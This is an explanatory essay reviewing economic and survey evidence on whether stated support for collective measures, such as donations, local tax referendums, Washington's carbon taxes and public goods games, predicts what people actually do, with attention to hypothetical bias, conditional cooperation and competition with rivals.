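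Both gaps concern level accuracy, but participants had said what people should give rather than what they themselves would give. That is closer to approving of a rule for everyone than to offering to contribute. Rank accuracy was better, since in both experiments participants who said people should give more also tended to give more themselves.

Hoffmann and colleagues then varied the conditions at random. In some versions of the game, a group's failure put another group's money at risk instead of its own, contributions had only a 70% chance of reaching the account, or groups had six members instead of three. They adjusted the threshold to keep it equally hard to reach. In the donation experiment, some of the forests were abroad, some trees were less likely to survive, and some projects depended less on any one donation. The table gives the increase in the gap, in standard deviations.

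| Condition | Game | Donations |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences fall on others | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Uncertain effect | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Each contribution matters less | 0.08 | No clear effect |
| All of these together | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Most of the effects are small, but they add up, and many collective commitments have all of these features. The game also had groups of only six, so it may understate how discouraging it is to be one contributor among millions.

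A wider gap doesn't always mean that people acted against their principles. Participants stated how much one ought to give only once in each experiment, for the version without any of these complications. Someone who thinks 80p is the right amount for a nearby forest that is sure to survive can give 40p to a riskier one abroad without being inconsistent. In either case, a government that relies on a poll may overestimate support, because people who support a simple version of a measure may not support the version the government carries out.

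People who fell further short of their own standard in the game also tended to fall further short when donating. This shortfall was larger among men and younger people, but did not differ clearly by income or education. The participants were not representative of their countries, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

Strengthening people's sense of what they ought to do does not necessarily make them cooperate. *We care, but delegate* (Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one with a representative sample in Italy and one with students in a laboratory. Participants who saw a video podcast about climate disasters became more concerned, thought that people should contribute more, and donated more to environmental causes. But they did not contribute more in a game much like Hoffmann's, where others could free ride. Capezzone and colleagues attribute this mainly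 to participants expecting that other players would not contribute. The experiments test whether stronger norms cause more action, not how accurately stated support predicts it. They suggest that a campaign can increase donations without increasing collective effort.

### Reports of past behaviour

Researchers can also ask people what they already do, rather than what they would do. In *Actions speak louder than words*, Bravo and Farjam (2022) measured the environmental attitudes, self-reported environmental behaviour and party loyalty of 805 US residents, then observed whether they bought carbon offsets, which fund emission cuts elsewhere. Self-reported and observed behaviour were almost uncorrelated, so the self-reports were almost useless for ranking people by how they acted. Party loyalty mainly predicted what people reported, not what they bought. Some participants may have described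 themselves as their political side would expect, in which case their answers reflected identity more than behaviour.

A larger body of evidence is more favourable. In 2014 Christine Kormos and Robert Gifford pooled 15 studies that compared people's reports of their environmental behaviour with objective measures of it. The studies covered 6,260 individuals or households and used meter readings, trained observers, or ratings by people such as spouses and housemates. *The Validity of Self-Report Measures of Pro-Environmental Behavior*, a summary by the North American Association for Environmental Education, gives the average correlation as 0.46. People who reported greener behaviour tended to behave that way, but their reports left 79% of the variation unexplained. The correlation was 0.61 for energy use but only 0.28 for recycling and other waste behaviour. The highest figure, 0.73 for clearing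 forest, came from a single study.

This too is evidence that self-reports rank people accurately, but not that people report the right amount of behaviour. Kormos and Gifford found signs of exaggeration. Women on average overreported their environmental behaviour, and reports were more accurate in studies with more men.

The two findings are compatible because the studies compared different things. Kormos and Gifford included only studies in which the report and the objective measure concerned the same behaviour. Bravo and Farjam compared general reports with one purchase, and someone who truthfully reports recycling and saving electricity may still have no interest in carbon offsets. Many of the behaviours in the pooled studies were also routines, and some, such as using less energy, save money. Buying an offset in an experiment is a new expense that doesn't save the buyer money. A survey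 may therefore help researchers identify households that use less energy without helping much to identify those that would pay into a new shared scheme.

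## Does support for a rule that binds everyone predict the vote?

People who gave nothing to WWF could still benefit if others gave. In a referendum on a tax, as with the council's lighting charge, someone who says yes pays only if everyone has to. Someone who wants the measure at its stated price therefore can't free-ride by telling a pollster yes and then voting no. Similarly, the ice hockey players in the economist Thomas Schelling's example would vote to make helmets compulsory but leave theirs off until the rule took effect.

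When support is higher in a poll than at the ballot box, people may have exaggerated their support or changed their minds, the poll may have described a different measure, or the people who answered may not resemble those who voted.

### Voting when the result counts

In theory, people answer a yes-or-no question about a compulsory charge honestly if they believe their answers count. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and Contingent Values*, add the condition that the vote must not affect what else voters may be offered. Suppose the £40 flood barrier is worth £50 to a resident. She should vote yes, but she may vote no if she expects the council to propose a £25 version after a defeat.

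Experiments broadly support the theory. In four studies that Poe and Vossler combine, researchers told participants exactly how much money they would gain and pay if a measure passed. Of 603 votes, 556 (92%) matched the voter's financial interest, and most of the mistakes involved small gains or losses.

Other experiments compared real votes with hypothetical ones. At a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, visitors voted in groups on whether everyone in the room should have to buy a souvenir ticket stub. In some groups the vote was binding, in others a majority for yes took effect only if a coin or die came up the right way, and in others the vote was hypothetical. The table shows the percentage who voted yes.

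| Study and price | Binding | 80% chance | 50% chance | 20% chance | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and List, $5 | 33 | – | 32 | – | 84 |
| Landry and List, $10 | 19 | – | 20 | – | 75 |
| Carson and colleagues, $10 | 46 | 41 | 48 | 44 | 60 |

Hypothetical votes on paying for a ticket stub greatly overstated support, even though nobody could have taken a stub without paying, so free riding can't be the whole explanation for hypothetical bias. When there was a one-in-five chance of having to pay, people voted much as they did when the result was certain to count. Similarly, students voting on whether to pay for a classroom recycling container were willing to pay about twice as much in a hypothetical vote as in a binding one. When the organisers said they would use the votes only as advice, students were willing to pay about as much as in a binding vote.

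The size and direction of the bias also vary by place. *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, by Ehmke, Lusk and List, compares real and hypothetical referendums in China, France, Indiana, Kansas and Niger. The bias differed between these places, and participants in Niger said they would pay less than they actually would, so a pollster can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every result.

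### Local ballots

A few researchers have surveyed people about measures that later went to a real vote. In *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003) studied a referendum in Corvallis, Oregon, on raising property taxes to improve the riverfront. They asked residents how they would vote, then used only the answers of people they confirmed had voted. This removed a common source of error, since many people who answer polls don't vote. The share of yes answers matched the result, and estimates of how much residents were willing to pay did not differ significantly between the survey and the election.

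In an earlier vote in the same city, on money for open space, the survey's accuracy depended on how undecided respondents were counted. *Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003) estimates from the election that the average household was willing to pay $48.89. The survey estimate was $75.43 with undecided respondents left out and $49.67 with them counted as voting no. Leaving them out would have overstated willingness to pay by 54%, about as much as in a typical study of hypothetical bias. People who remain unsure plausibly tend to reject a new tax. But in the riverfront study, the match between survey and vote did not depend on counting most of the undecided as no, so a pollster could not have known in advance which treatment was right.

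The clearest match between stated support and a vote comes from North Scituate, a Rhode Island village considering a public water supply. Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, surveyed residents before anyone had scheduled or announced a referendum. The survey was meant to help a village committee decide whether to hold one, so residents had reason to think their answers mattered. At a cost of $250 per household every quarter, 48.4% said they would vote yes, and 45.7% of voters did so in the binding referendum that followed. Chance could easily produce a difference of 2.7 percentage points, and the survey correctly indicated that the measure lacked a majority.

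This result is more impressive because the charge of $1,000 a year is far larger than the sums in most experiments on hypothetical bias, where the bias seemed to grow with the amount. Large costs evidently don't always make stated support unreliable. But residents knew what a water supply was and would get much of the benefit in their own homes.

A Swiss study, *Contingent valuation and real referendum behaviour* by Schläpfer, Roschewitz and Hanley, had less encouraging results. In the summer of 1996, interviewers asked 816 people in and around Winterthur, in the canton of Zurich, to imagine a vote on a programme to protect the landscape of the nearby Weinland region, and to say how much extra tax they would accept. That September, the canton voted on spending 10 million francs more a year on nature and heritage, and 57% approved. The researchers later asked the same people how they had voted.

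Anyone whose stated willingness to pay exceeded their estimated share of the tax was predicted to vote yes. The results below are for the 123 voters with usable answers.

| | Voted yes | Voted no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted yes | 90 | 17 | 107 |
| Predicted no | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Everyone | 95 | 28 | 123 |

The answers predicted fairly well who would vote yes. Of those predicted to vote yes, 84% did, compared with 31% of those predicted to vote no. But the sums people said they would pay were far too high. Those who voted no had named an average of 330 francs a year, while the measure would have cost them about 10. Schläpfer and colleagues suspect that many people hadn't considered their budgets.

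Some of the mismatch may come from the study's design. The real measure covered the whole canton and also paid for historic buildings, so a person could support one proposal and oppose the other. Respondents were also recalling a vote from nearly five years earlier. Among those who returned usable questionnaires and said they had voted, 72% reported voting yes, although official approval was 60% in the city and 40% in the rural area. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people name unrealistic sums than that polls mispredict votes.

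### Whether people believe the survey matters

Residents of North Scituate were advising a committee, while respondents to the Swiss survey were imagining a vote. In *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, Vossler and Watson tested more directly whether it matters if respondents believe their answers will affect the outcome. In November 2010, voters in Middleborough, Massachusetts, decided whether to raise property taxes to pay for open space, recreation and protecting the water supply. The increase would cost survey respondents an average of about $21 a year. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid provoking opposition, and only 6% of first-wave respondents knew a referendum was coming.

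The measure passed with 53.5% of the vote. Of survey respondents who later voted, 50.7% had said yes. That share was 57.4% among those who thought officials would take the survey into account at least a little, but only 25.6% among the 19% who thought officials would ignore it. People who thought their answers didn't matter thus understated support, whereas such people overstated it in the Tucson experiments.

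The full survey was off by 2.9 points for the whole town, but by an average of 6.0 points in its six precincts. Leaving out people who doubted that the survey counted reduced the average precinct error to 3.9 points, though it raised the error for the whole town to 3.9 points.

The case for leaving out doubters is still not conclusive, because Vossler and Watson did not assign beliefs at random. Residents who distrust the town government may both expect it to ignore a survey and oppose giving it more money. If so, they would have voted no in the referendum too, and a forecast should include them. The ballot was secret, so nobody can check how they voted.

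### Washington's carbon taxes

The main counterexample comes from Washington State, which in 2016 held the first American popular vote on a carbon tax. Initiative 732 would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 per ton, with the rate rising over time, and returned the revenue through a lower sales tax and payments to low-income workers. It got 40.8% of the vote. In 2018, Initiative 1631 kept the same starting price but would have spent most of the revenue on clean energy, forests and other environmental projects. It got 43.4%.

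National polls had suggested more support. *It's Ideology, Stupid* (Marinescu, Anderson and Shor, 2019) cites a 2016 survey in which 50% of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels, and a 2018 survey in which 68% supported making fossil fuel companies pay a carbon tax. Because the 2018 question was about companies paying, people could approve without expecting to pay anything themselves.

Marinescu and colleagues ran their own survey with wording from the 2018 initiative. On the evening before the election and on election day, they collected about 4,000 responses across the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its users are younger and more liberal than the general population, so the researchers gave less weight to groups with too many respondents. The adjusted survey predicted votes for the House of Representatives very accurately,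 but it predicted 66% support for the carbon tax in Washington, 23 points more than the actual vote.

An adjustment that worked for candidates therefore failed for a tax. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that their respondents liked carbon taxes more than other people of the same age and politics did. Some polls were less wrong. Mother Jones reported that recent polls had suggested a close result in 2018.

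The researchers also used the survey to estimate how much the campaigns had changed opinion, by comparing respondents in Washington with politically and demographically similar respondents elsewhere. Support for the initiative was 20 points lower in Washington. The obvious explanation was that only Washington residents had lived through two carbon tax campaigns. Gleckman reports in *Why Carbon Taxes Are So Hard To Pass* that the groups differed little in their support for 11 other environmental measures, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a general difference in support for environmental policy.

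The estimate assumes that, without the campaigns, people in Washington would have viewed this tax as similar people elsewhere did. The other 11 measures make this more plausible but don't rule out a local objection to carbon taxes in particular. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of campaign messages, because Washington residents were about to vote on a tax they might have to pay, while everyone else was considering a hypothetical one. Some of the 20 points might have appeared without any campaigning, because the decision was real. Surveying the same Washington residents before and after the campaign would have been a stronger test, but it still couldn't have separated the effect of the advertisements from that of the approaching vote.

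The 20 points are the difference between two groups' answers to the same survey, so they also don't measure how far the survey missed the result. The 23-point error is the difference between answers and votes. The underlying paper, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor's *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop US Melting the Poles?* (2019), doesn't mention the campaign estimate in its 2022 abstract. The abstract bases its warning about polls on a forecast that no other state was liberal enough to pass Washington's policies.

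### Why did the carbon taxes lose support?

Organised opposition is an obvious possible reason the taxes failed. In 2018, opponents spent $31.6 million and supporters $16.4 million. Gleckman adds that opponents persuaded voters to think of the measure as a tax, although the ballot called it a fee. But in 2016 supporters spent $3.2 million and opponents $1.4 million, and the proposal did worse. Money therefore can't be the only reason the taxes failed. It may still have mattered, because the 2018 initiative was designed to appeal more to liberals and might have done better against a weaker opposition campaign.

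That redesign also provides a rough test of whether people vote no to hold out for a better offer. Many progressives disliked the 2016 plan because they wanted the revenue spent on green projects, and two years later they could vote for a plan that did this. Support rose by only 3.4 points in the more liberal precincts and fell by 0.7 in the more conservative ones, so holding out for a different version was probably not the main reason the first plan lost.

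Price seems to have mattered too, since precincts with longer car commutes and larger homes gave the taxes less support. But Marinescu and colleagues found that ideology mattered far more. Voting on other ballot measures, such as gun safety and the minimum wage, accounted for more than 90% of the variation in support between precincts.

That figure shows why some precincts were more favourable than others, but not why average support was below half. A cost that bothers everyone equally could defeat a measure without explaining any of the variation between precincts. The Washington Research Council's *Based on Washington's experience, a carbon tax probably wouldn't pass by initiative* quotes the study as concluding that, for the average voter, the cost of the tax explains most of the opposition. Voters did not believe the 2016 plan would compensate them for higher energy prices and put little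 value on the projects in the 2018 plan. According to the more cautious 2022 abstract, expected energy costs partly explain the opposition.

A preference for the status quo may have added to these doubts. Gleckman points out that voters faced immediate costs in return for uncertain future benefits. Someone who mildly favours an idea in a survey could therefore vote against it when the change is imminent. That fits the open-space ballot in Corvallis, where counting undecided people as opponents predicted the result correctly. Marinescu and colleagues can't tell whether Washington voters learned that they disliked the tax or whether the opposition's advertising persuaded them.

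The contrast with Corvallis and North Scituate may also reflect who benefits. A riverfront or a village water supply mainly serves the people who pay for it, whereas a carbon tax in one state mainly benefits people elsewhere, so states can still free ride on one another. On the street without lamps, suppose the council could charge only 40 of the 100 households. Each would pay £100 and get £80 worth of light, a loss of £20, although each would gain £100 if the charge covered the whole street. In general, when a rule binds *k* households, each of them gains *kb* − *c*, so with these numbers the rule has to bind more than 50 households to leave them better off.

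A voter can therefore support a national carbon tax and reject a state one without being inconsistent. Gleckman reports that Adele Morris, his colleague at the Tax Policy Center, thinks a national tax might do better, partly because it would be a more credible response to climate change. It might also win business support by replacing other regulations. This helps explain why Washington's vote fell short of national polls about national policies, but not the survey's 23-point error, because that survey used the wording of the state initiative.

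### Other binding rules

The local studies suggest that a government can learn a good deal from a survey that describes a definite project, states what each household will pay, and gives people reason to believe their answers count. That probably applies to other local charges for roads, parks or water. But the evidence comes from only a few places and is weakest for measures that provoke a serious opposition campaign. Supporters of the Middleborough measure avoided such a campaign by keeping quiet, which a national government could hardly do.

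For a rule that imposes visible costs on a well-funded industry or divides people along party lines, Washington is the better guide. Early support for such a rule is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If a campaign did reduce support by 20 points, a proposal that started at 75% would keep its majority and one that started at 65% would lose it, but a single estimate from one state is not enough to assume the same drop elsewhere. Pollsters would learn more by telling respondents the strongest arguments on both sides and the likely cost, and by polling them again as the vote approaches.

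Legislatures can also make rules without a referendum. Marinescu and colleagues point out that American states often enact policies that most of their residents don't support, so a liberal legislature might pass a carbon tax that its voters would reject. A survey that accurately predicts a referendum may therefore not predict whether a government will adopt the measure.

The results carry over least well to agreements among companies or countries. In a town referendum, 51% can oblige the other 49% to pay, but a treaty or industry agreement usually binds only those who join, and members may be able to leave. A company may be sincere when it says it would accept a rule for the whole industry, yet refuse to sign an agreement that leaves out its main competitor.

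## Why do people who support a shared measure wait for others to act?

Free riding is one reason people who support a rule for everyone may not act before it exists. They may also hold back because they compare themselves with others. Conditional cooperators want to do their share as long as others do theirs, and competitors may accept a burden but not want to fall behind rivals who avoid it. Unlike a free rider, a conditional cooperator will act once enough others do.

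### The public goods game

Economists study conditional cooperation with the public goods game. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used a version in which each of four players received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who gave nothing. Contributing a token therefore lost a player 0.6 tokens, although the group as a whole received 1.6. If all four contributed everything, each finished with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each finished with 20. If one player kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that player finished with 44 and the others with 24.

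In an ordinary contribution game, someone who gives little may be selfish or may just expect the others to give little. Fischbacher and colleagues distinguished these explanations by asking each player for two decisions. Players first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, a die picked one player to contribute according to the table, while the other three gave the amounts they had first chosen. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, and a fourth player who had written 5 in that row gave 5.

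In each row of the table, a player offered to contribute a certain amount if the others contributed a stated average, and the researchers held players to these offers. Because the average was given, players' expectations of others couldn't affect their answers. Players were anonymous and played only once, so they had no reputation to build. Someone who cared only about money would have written zero in every row.

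The 44 players were students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics.

| Pattern in the table | Players | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more when others gave more | 22 | 50% |
| Gave nothing, whatever others gave | 13 | 30% |
| Gave more up to a point, then less | 6 | 14% |
| Other | 3 | 7% |

Half of the players, 22 in all, were conditional cooperators, but only 4 of them matched the others' average exactly in every row. Most gave somewhat less, and only 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above that average.

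A sample of 44 is small, but Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same table with 140 students and found similar shares, with 55% conditional cooperators and 23% free riders. So many people who say they would contribute if others did probably mean it. But roughly a quarter to a third of players gave nothing even when everyone else gave everything, and in a survey those players could say they would contribute without having to give any money.

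### Why contributions decline

When people play the game repeatedly, they usually start by giving a fair amount and then give less and less. Learning that they earn more by keeping their tokens does not fully explain this decline. The economist James Andreoni found that players began cooperating again when he restarted the game, which they would not have done if they had simply learned to free ride.

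Fischbacher and Gächter offer a different explanation. Besides filling in the table, their students played ten rounds in groups that the researchers reshuffled each time. In every round, the students guessed how much the others would give and earned a little extra for accurate guesses. Contributions averaged 8 tokens in the first round and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round.

Contributions can fall almost to zero even in a group with no free riders. Suppose that each member gives 75% of what they expect the others to give, and expects the others to give what they gave in the last round. If everyone begins by expecting 12 tokens, they give 9 in the first round, 6.75 in the second and 5.06 in the third. In round *t* each member gives 12 × 0.75^*t* tokens, which is less than 1 by the tenth round, even though everyone has kept an offer to give three-quarters of what the others give.

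Contributions fall more slowly if people revise their expectations more slowly. If members move their expectations only halfway towards what others have just given, they give 9, then 7.88, then 6.89, and still give 2.7 in the tenth round. The real students behaved more like this, with expectations that were roughly a weighted average of their previous expectation and what others had just given, with slightly more weight on the previous expectation.

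Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to find out what drove the decline. When the simulated players matched their expectations exactly, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, so growing pessimism alone was not the cause. When the simulation combined the students' tables with the way the students had formed expectations, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. They also fell when the researchers removed the free riders by giving every simulated player the same average table. Under that table, each player gave about 1 token plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. With this rule, contributions stop falling at about 1.7 tokens, where players give as much as the others do. In the real game, where some players were free riders, contributions kept falling in the last rounds.

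A group can therefore fail even though most of its members are willing to cooperate and keep their word, so final contributions alone don't show whether members meant what they said. Each member decides what counts as a fair response and tends to give a little less than others gave. A conditional pledge that states a fixed sum avoids this, because a member either pays it or breaks the pledge. Fischbacher and Gächter also mention punishment, rewards and communication as ways to sustain cooperation.

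The tables predicted individual behaviour moderately well. Students whose tables listed higher contributions on average also gave more over the ten rounds, with a correlation of 0.40. But most students gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that the students may have been trying to encourage others to give.

### Unpaid versions of the game

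Hypothetical bias may affect conditional offers too. After their experiment, Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in the contribution table again, this time hypothetically, and got almost identical answers. But the students had just made the same choices for money, so they could repeat them.

Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, ran a harder test with 259 students in Verona. The students played a prisoner's dilemma for money, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player received €15 if both cooperated and €6 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got €19. The students said what they would do if the other player cooperated and if the other player did not. At least a week earlier, they had answered the same questions in an online survey about an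 imaginary exchange with different sums.

| Type | Unpaid survey | Paid game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only if the other does | 83% | 78% |
| Never cooperates | 8% | 19% |
| Always cooperates | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperates only if the other does not | 2% | 1% |

The survey estimated the share of conditional cooperators almost correctly but identified fewer than half of the free riders. A survey that misses free riders will make a voluntary scheme look safer than it is.

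Fallucchi and colleagues emphasise that 72% of the students were the same type in both versions, but about 66% would have matched by chance even if the two sets of answers had been unrelated, because most students were conditional cooperators both times. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Survey answers still partly predicted who would cooperate conditionally for money. Of the 214 students who cooperated conditionally in the survey, 176 (82%) also did so for money, compared with 26 of the other 45 (58%). The survey also predicted behaviour better than questions about personality, trust or altruism, most of which predicted little. Even an index of attitudes to teamwork, which included whether people did their part only if others did, had no clear relationship with behaviour in the paid game.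 Pollsters who want to know whether people would cooperate conditionally should therefore describe a specific situation and ask what they would do in it. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that well-designed hypothetical games can reliably replace paid ones. Their figures support this better for estimating how common conditional cooperation is than for identifying who will cooperate.

### Falling behind rivals

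People who compete with each other also wait because anyone who accepts a burden alone loses ground to rivals. Nobody loses ground if everyone accepts the same burden.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) gives the best-known example. After a blow from a hockey stick badly injured the Boston player Teddy Green, *Newsweek* asked why so few professionals wore helmets. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared that opponents would make fun of them. One admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he was still playing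 without one in Boston's televised games.

The magazine's interviews don't show how many players felt this way. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots.

These players can be consistent, like the households that vote for a lighting charge but give nothing to a collection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a helmet's safety is worth 5 points to a player. In one version, the helmet also slows him down, so he loses 8 points when he wears one against bareheaded opponents and gains 8 when he plays bareheaded against opponents in helmets. In the other version, the helmet doesn't affect his play, but he loses 8 points to ridicule if he is the only one wearing it. The table shows his position relative to a league in which nobody wears a helmet.

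| Who wears a helmet | Helmets slow players down | Others ridicule a lone wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only he does | −3 | −3 |
| Everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone except him | 8 | 0 |

In both versions, a player should vote for the helmet rule, because he prefers 5 points to nothing, but should not wear a helmet alone, because he would lose 3. If helmets slow players down, he can gain 3 points by taking his off once everyone else is wearing one, so the league must keep enforcing the rule. If ridicule was the only problem, he is better off keeping his on once others wear theirs, so the league could drop the rule and players would still wear helmets.

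Schelling draws the same general distinction between situations that need enforcement and those where people only have to switch together. In the second kind, he writes, people can get stuck because nobody will go first unless they are confident that enough others will follow. A rule may also change how an act reflects on the person who does it. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

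A competitor can also become less willing to join once others have acted. When whaling fleets agree to limit their catch, each fleet that complies leaves more whales for those outside the agreement. Schelling contrasts this with a group that shares the cost of a lighthouse, where each new member makes joining cheaper. He also points out that if enough fleets hunt without limit, those that limit their catch may gain nothing, however many of them there are. A fleet that refuses to sign until its main rivals do may therefore be right that a partial agreement would fail.

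Some people care about their position relative to others for its own sake. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income, even though prices were the same. People with that preference would have a strong reason to refuse a sacrifice that their rivals did not share. But the choice was hypothetical and the respondents came from a single institution, so the survey is weak evidence of how much income people would give up to stay ahead.

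### Reports of what others do

If people are waiting for others, telling them that many others have acted should make them act too. The economists Frey and Meier (2004) tested this in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*. Each semester, the University of Zurich asked its students whether they wanted to give 7 francs to a fund for students in financial difficulty, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, or both. The researchers randomly chose 2,000 students who were past their first year. They told half of them that 64% of students had contributed and the other half that 46% had. Both figures were true; one came from a recent semester and the other was a ten-year average.

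Of the students who saw the higher figure, 77.0% gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7% of those who saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain this 2.3-point difference. When Frey and Meier accounted for how often each student had given before, the estimated difference rose to 4.6 points. They describe this as significant at the 1% level, but the test statistic they report, 2.20, corresponds to about 3%. The evidence for an effect is reasonable but not overwhelming.

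The message hardly affected students who had always given or never given. More than half of the students had always given and about a tenth never had, so the effect came mainly from the minority who had given only some of the time. A campaign that publicises how many people contribute will probably influence undecided people more than committed supporters or firm free riders.

The experiment also shows why surveys can exaggerate conditional cooperation. Frey and Meier asked a separate group of students what share of students they thought contributed. Those who expected 64% were about 11.5 points more likely to give than those who expected 46%. That is more than twice the difference between students who were told 64% and students who were told 46%. Part of the larger difference probably arises because generous people assume others are generous too. When Frey and Meier controlled for past giving,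 it fell to 5.3 points.

*What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025) cites a global survey in which each extra percentage point of perceived willingness in others was associated with an increase of nearly half a point in a respondent's own willingness to contribute. If these respondents also projected their own views onto others, perceived willingness influences them less than that figure implies. Some evidence does come from outside surveys and laboratories. The same review describes research showing that forest communities with more conditional cooperators manage their forests more effectively.

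Meier (2006), in *Does framing matter for conditional cooperation?*, used a later field experiment to test whether the way a message described other people's behaviour mattered. People followed the majority whether they learned how many had contributed or how many had not, but the relationship was weaker in the second case. Organisers can therefore lose some of the benefit of high participation by complaining about the people who stayed out.

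The best-known large study is the economist Hunt Allcott's 2011 analysis of randomised trials of letters that compared American households' electricity use with that of their neighbours. The trials covered about 600,000 households, and the letters reduced electricity use by about 2% on average, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day for a household that uses 30. With so many households, the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. But the letters also gave advice on saving energy, and using less electricity lowers a household's bill, so a wish to do one's share may not explain the whole effect.

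The effects of comparison with others are too small to explain most of the gap between what people say and what they do. In Zurich, raising the reported share of contributors by 18 percentage points increased giving by about 4.6 points, or roughly a quarter of a point for each point. If everyone responded this way to each new figure, a subsidy that directly raised giving by 10 points would raise it by another 2.6 points as people learned of the increase, then by 0.7, and so on, for a total of about 13.4. Social comparison would add to the subsidy's effect, but it would not lead everyone to contribute.

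A single message may be too weak a test, as in the WWF experiments. The Zurich figures were also about small donations that most students already made. The effect could be larger for a new measure that people think will fail without wide participation, or smaller for one that costs much more.

### Distinguishing comparison from self-interest

Free riders, conditional cooperators and competitors can all sincerely support the same rule, and all can sign a pledge that binds nobody until everyone has signed. A vote for the rule or a signature on the pledge therefore doesn't show which of the three a person is.

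People's motives are easier to tell apart after others have acted, if nobody can punish them for holding back. A purely selfish person then keeps the money, while a conditional cooperator contributes. A competitor contributes if the only obstacle was the disadvantage of acting alone, but not if holding back would now bring an advantage over everyone else. The table in the public goods game comes close to this test. The half of the players who gave more when others did cannot have done so to earn more in the game.

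Outside the laboratory, selfish people may cooperate because they expect others to respond. Suppose one player in the Verona game moves first and the other sees the choice. A selfish first mover gets €6 by not cooperating. If a share *p* of possible partners will return cooperation and the rest never cooperate, the first mover can expect €15*p* by cooperating, which exceeds €6 when *p* is above 40%. Since 78% of the Verona students were conditional cooperators, a selfish first mover should cooperate. Whether someone goes first or waits therefore doesn't prove whether they are generous or selfish.

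Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, points out that neither altruism nor warm glow, the pleasure of giving, depends on whether others cooperate. Frey and Meier add that a pure altruist, who cares only about how much a cause receives, should give less after hearing that others are giving. The Zurich students gave more, which is hard to explain by altruism alone, but they may have taken others' donations as a sign that the funds were worth supporting. That explanation doesn't work for the laboratory game, where the researchers told players exactly what the project would pay.

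Confusion is harder to rule out. A player who doesn't understand the game may copy others in the hope that they understand it. Fischbacher and colleagues made every player answer ten control questions correctly, which reduces the problem. Some researchers still think self-interest explains more than conditional cooperation does (e.g. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, *Selfish learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public goods games*, 2021). Researchers can test this by having people play with a computer that gains nothing from their contributions, because anyone who still matches its contributions can't be doing so out of fairness.

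Concern about relative position needs a separate test, because falling behind usually costs money too. A company that holds back a product may lose customers to a rival, and wanting to avoid that is ordinary self-interest. To test whether people care about rank itself, researchers would have to change what rivals receive without changing what the person receives. For example, a player could choose between 30 tokens for everyone and 28 for herself with 10 for each of the others. A selfish player takes the 30, while one who cares enough about being ahead takes the 28. For a company, the equivalent would be an offer to cover all the profits it would lose by holding back alone. If the company accepted, money was the obstacle, and if it still refused, it probably cared about staying ahead.

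## Do people misjudge how willing others are, and how willing they are themselves?

In climate surveys around the world, people say they are willing to pay but think that most others are not. Many climate researchers think people hold back because they are waiting for others to act and underestimate how willing those others are. But the same answers would appear if people judged others fairly well and overestimated their own willingness.

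### Willingness in 125 countries

*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans underestimated how many of their fellow citizens tried to fight global warming. The same four economists followed this with the largest survey on this subject, adding questions to the 2021 and 2022 Gallup World Poll. Interviewers spoke to 129,902 people, by telephone or face to face, in 125 countries that have 92% of the world's population.

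The interviewers asked people whether they would be "willing to contribute 1% of your household income every month to fight global warming", and explained that this meant $1 of every $100. Worldwide, 69% said yes, another 6% would give a smaller share, and 26% would give nothing. The share who said yes ranged from 30% to 93% across countries and tended to be higher in poorer ones. Interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 other people being asked the same questions in their country were willing. The average guess was 43%, 26 percentage points too low, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

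It is unclear what people were agreeing to, because the question did not specify who would receive the money or whether everyone else would have to pay too. Some may have imagined a tax and others a monthly donation, so the 69% who said yes probably include both people who approve of a rule for everyone and people who would give on their own. The answers do predict, to some extent, who gives more. In the American survey, people also divided money between themselves and a climate charity, and those who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more than those who said they would not.

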